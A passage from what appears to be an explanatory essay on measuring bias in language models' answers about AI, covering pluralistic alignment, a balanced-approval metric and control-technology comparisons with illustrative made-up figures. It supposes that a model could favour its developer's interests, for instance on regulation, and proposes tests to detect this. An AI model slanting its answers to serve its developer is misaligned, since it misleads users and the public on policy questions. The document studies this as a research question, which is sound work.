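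Someone must also decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if it has some evidence behind it or if significant parts of the population would accept it. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 5% of the public and 19% of experts expected AI to lead to more jobs. If 10% support were enough, that answer would count as reasonable when the population is experts, but when it is the public, the answer would count only if it had enough evidence behind it.

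Under *steerable pluralism*, the model answers from a perspective the user chooses, such as a trade union's or a start-up founder's. This can help users prepare for a debate or understand an opponent. But the model might stereotype the group, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that steering could worsen polarisation and create echo chambers. The developer would still need a default answer for users who don't specify a perspective.

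*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how a model should respond to disagreement from whose judgements should define success. A developer could therefore use the public as the reference population without making the model copy the public's percentages. A poll would help the developer identify which views to include, and the model would present them all to each user.

Stray and colleagues propose judging a reply by how much people on opposing sides approve of it. The two sides' average approval scores, *s*₁ and *s*₂, range from 0 to 1. The method first removes any reply if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. It then chooses the remaining reply with the smallest difference |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

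Suppose two sides give the first of three replies approval of 0.80 and 0.50, the second 0.68 and 0.66, and the third 0.50 and 0.50. The method removes the third reply, although it is perfectly balanced, because both sides prefer the second. It then chooses the second over the first because the two sides' approval differs by only 0.02, compared with 0.30 for the first.

The researchers tested this standard with 7,434 Americans and 20 political issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. Replies that gave each side a short paragraph met it most often. On average, the two sides' approval of these replies differed by less than 5% and was less than 10% below their approval of replies that took their own side. People who disagreed strongly about a policy could therefore agree that a reply was good, even though it didn't mirror either side's views. This makes balanced approval a promising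 alternative to mirroring for disputes about values. It doesn't test accuracy, because people can approve of a false statement.

The method might work less well for questions about AI. Stray and colleagues recognise that one side could approve less of AI replies because it distrusts AI in general. Supporters of strict AI regulation may be more likely to distrust AI, so they might give a fair reply a low rating because a machine wrote it. The developer could then mistake the low rating for a sign of a fault in the reply.

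### What would make a gap evidence of bias

The clearest evidence of systematic error comes from comparing a model's answers with known values. Trabelsi and colleagues' job-title test, for example, showed that AI titles raised salary estimates more than recorded pay would justify. Researchers can check forecasts only once the outcome is known, and one wrong forecast wouldn't show systematic error. The errors would have to lean the same way across many items, such as by repeatedly overstating AI's benefits.

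Researchers can test for undue favour by checking whether models' answers follow their developers' interests, as Finke and Casper did with negative news stories. A poll could include policies that help some developers and hurt others. For example, a ban on releasing model weights would hurt companies that release them and might help companies that don't. If each company's models tended to take the position that benefits that company, the public baseline couldn't explain the difference, because every model would be compared with the same baseline.

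The researchers should record which answers would help each company before they see the results, since almost any answer can look self-serving afterwards. Support for strict regulation, for example, might reflect concern for public safety, or it might favour a large developer that could afford to comply more easily than its smaller rivals. Even answers that favoured a model's developer wouldn't prove that anyone intended them to. One expert told Pew that models become racist or sexist because of ignorance about the training data, not because a malicious programmer deliberately makes them so. A model could similarly come to favour its developer by accident.

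Another test is whether the gap is larger for AI than for other technologies. Suppose a survey asks the same people whether AI, gene editing and nuclear power will each have a positive effect on the country, and researchers give a model the same three items. All the figures in this table are made up:

| Technology | Model: positive | Public: positive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 50% | 20% | +30 points |
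| Gene editing | 47% | 22% | +25 points |
| Nuclear power | 51% | 23% | +28 points |

The average gap for the two control technologies is (25 + 28)/2 = 26.5 points. The part of the gap that is specific to AI is therefore

30 − 26.5 = 3.5 points.

Most of the 30-point gap isn't specific to AI. The model may favor technology in general, or it may tend to choose positive answers whatever the subject. The remaining 3.5 points could be due to chance. If each gap had a margin of error of six points and the errors were independent, the margin for the 3.5-point difference would be 6 × √(1 + ½), or about seven points. The AI-specific gap could then be from about −4 to +11 points.

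The result also depends on the choice of control technologies. The difference would be five points with gene editing as the only control and two with only nuclear power. Researchers should therefore choose several technologies in advance, and the public's views of them should be similar, as they are in the table. If 90% of people expected a technology to have a positive effect, the model's figure could be at most ten points higher, and almost any gap for AI would look large by comparison.

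A difference of 3.5 points would weaken the claim that the model specifically promotes AI, but it wouldn't show that the model's answers are accurate, because they could be too optimistic about all three technologies. If the control gaps were only +5 and +8 points, the AI-specific gap would be 23.5 points, and general enthusiasm for technology could no longer explain most of the model's gap from the public on AI. The model's answers might exaggerate AI's benefits or serve its developer's interests, but the public might also be underestimating AI more than the other two technologies. To choose between these explanations, researchers would still need to compare the model's answers with known values and with those from other developers' models.
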